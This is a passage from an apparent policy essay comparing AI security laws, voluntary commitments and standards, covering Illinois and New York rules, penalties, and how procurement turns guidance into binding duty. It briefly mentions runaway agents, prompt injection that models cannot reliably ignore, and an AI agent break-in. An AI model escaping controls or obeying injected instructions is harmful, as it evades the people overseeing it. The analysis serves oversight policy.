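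Employees are another source of information. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting process and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices an unprotected copy of the weights may not be covered.

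New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois's audits begin. The largest developers must register with the state, publish a framework that covers weight security, and submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business doesn't come under these duties just by buying an AI application, such as an expenses agent. New York doesn't require audits, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in backing, will evaluate advanced systems and help a state office review the frameworks. Reviewing a framework is again a document check, so whether anyone tests the controls themselves will depend largely on whether the centre's evaluations cover companies' internal security.

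Both states can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. The penalty is too small, compared with the cost of delaying a data centre, to change a decision about shielding. Bad publicity from an audit may matter more. Victims can't sue under either law, because both expressly rule out private lawsuits and leave enforcement to the state, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

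### Promises that a company can withdraw

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. In its favour, the accord applies to the companies wherever they operate, and they agreed to outside auditors within weeks of the summer's incidents, 15 months before Illinois can require them. The federal government strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, so it may accept nothing stronger than the accord for now.

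Companies can change their voluntary commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is easy to defend as strategy, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the less careful ones end up with the most capable models. But a commitment that lapses when rivals are close offers the least protection when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners on security.

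Illinois's law would not have prevented the change, because a developer may rewrite its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Unlike a purely voluntary policy, though, the law makes it illegal for a developer to break its framework while it is in force. It also prohibits materially false statements about following the framework.

| Instrument | Who checks | From | Maximum penalty |
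|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York RAISE Act | A state office, with a university centre | January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois audit requirement | An auditor the developer hires | January 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| White House accord | An external auditor | September 2026 | None |

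### Rules, principles or goodwill?

The best argument for detailed rules is that an outsider can check them. A tester can determine whether a system meets the rule "The email service shall close a connection when the credential expires" without judging how much risk the company is willing to accept. Rules also put companies on equal terms, which would address Nevo's worry about careful companies falling behind. If every cloud provider had to offer error correction on its Nvidia processors, for example, none could gain an advantage by leaving it out.

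That rule would also have become outdated. Since the University of Toronto's attack on error correction, an operator could meet the rule and still be exposed, and a regulator would need months or years to amend it. Rules can also stay in force after the evidence stops supporting them. For years, policies required staff at many organisations to change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against the practice in 2017, since people tend to choose predictable variations of the old password, but an auditor with an old checklist could still fail a firm for following the newer advice.

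Broad principles adapt much better. The AI Act's requirement for "adequate" protection applied to processors with error correction before the Toronto attack and still applies after it, but the operator now has to take different measures to meet it. A principle also lets small and large firms protect their systems differently. However, the firm first judges what is adequate, and its judgement stands unless somebody with enough knowledge and access challenges it. Where no regulator has that knowledge or access, a principle gives a firm almost as much freedom as a voluntary code.

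Supporters of voluntary standards can cite their speed, as with the October practices on runaway agents. People may also discuss failures more openly in a working group than with a regulator who can fine them. But voluntary standards depend on goodwill and are weakest where a measure mainly protects outsiders, as padding chatbot traffic does.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a course between these positions. They place each requirement on a spectrum from principles to rules. They recommend that policymakers start by making high-level principles compulsory, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As practices mature, more requirements should become rules, though some could be rules from the start.

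They list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that someone who rejects them might prefer more rules. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. Two more are that regulators lack expertise, and that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The other three are that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, have incentives that differ from the public interest, and can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

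The assumptions about how little is known fit some parts of AI security much better than others. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore injected instructions, so a detailed rule on that would be premature. But engineers have blocked network traffic by default for decades, and NIST has written detailed security controls since 2005. The barrier missing from Irregular's test environment was an ordinary control of this kind. By Schuett and colleagues' reasoning, lawmakers could turn such measures into rules now and use principles for model behaviour.

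Lawmakers have since carried out the first step of the proposal more fully than the other two. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have broadly worded laws that require large developers to manage risks. Close oversight comes later. The EU's evaluation capacity is planned for 2027 and Illinois's audits for 2028, and New York's Attorney General did not announce a dedicated AI enforcement unit until 17 November 2026. In the meantime, few people outside the companies are equipped to check whether developers are meeting their legal duties. The assumption that developers can handle uncertainty seems safe, since the heaviest American duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

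### How voluntary documents gain force

A document can become binding without any change to its text. NIST's SP 800-53 is the clearest precedent. NIST published this catalogue of security controls in 2005, under a 2002 law that made federal agencies responsible for following NIST's security standards, and a 2006 standard required agencies to choose their controls from it. Private firms could still ignore it, but from 2011 the government's FedRAMP programme required cloud providers that wanted federal customers to implement the controls and have an independent assessor check them. Defence contractors had to accept a clause requiring them to follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of controls derived from the same catalogue.

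The defence department at first relied largely on contractors' own statements. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying the required controls, and the department has since begun introducing outside certification. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million to settle a case in which a former cybersecurity manager accused it of misleading the government about its compliance. He sued under a law that lets insiders act on the government's behalf and share the money recovered. Purchasing contracts had made a voluntary catalogue mandatory, and firms that exaggerated their compliance then risked legal action. Once NIST finishes its AI overlays, an agency could write them into its contracts in the same way.

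ETSI's AI standard can also spread through contracts. The AI Standards Hub suggests that organisations refer to it in procurement and supplier requirements. Under the standard, a developer or operator that uses an external provider should ensure that the provider follows it too. If a bank insists on this, its chatbot supplier has to comply to keep the business, even if no law requires it. The bank should also ask for test results, because a supplier can easily sign a clause covering 72 provisions without reading them.

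Lawmakers can write part of a standard into law. The British government wrote a code of practice for consumer devices in 2018, ETSI turned it into a European Standard, EN 303 645, and Britain made some of it law in 2024. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australia has required makers of smart devices to meet security rules based on the same standard since March 2026. Both countries chose a few requirements that are easy to check, such as a ban on shared default passwords and a way for outsiders to report flaws. The AI standard also went from a British code to an ETSI standard, but it has not yet become law. If lawmakers adopt parts of it, the provisions on publishing hashes and having a policy for reporting vulnerabilities would suit law better than the one on withstanding attacks, because they are easier to check.

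Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements, including independent audits, are equivalent to those of its own law. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the designated document instead. If it fails to meet that document's standards, it violates the Illinois law, even if the document is only guidance. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting one of its duties if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU's code of practice.

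Courts can also use guidance to decide whether a company took reasonable care, as the National Law Review predicts they will with the October practices, and they can require more than an industry already does. In a 1932 American case, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm after its boats missed the weather forecast because they had no working radios. The court held the company liable even though few tugboats had radios, because the precaution was cheap and the danger serious. A company that suffered a break-in by an AI agent could try the same argument against a developer that owned a monitor but hadn't connected it. The company would have to prove what the developer knew and when, using records mostly held by the developer.
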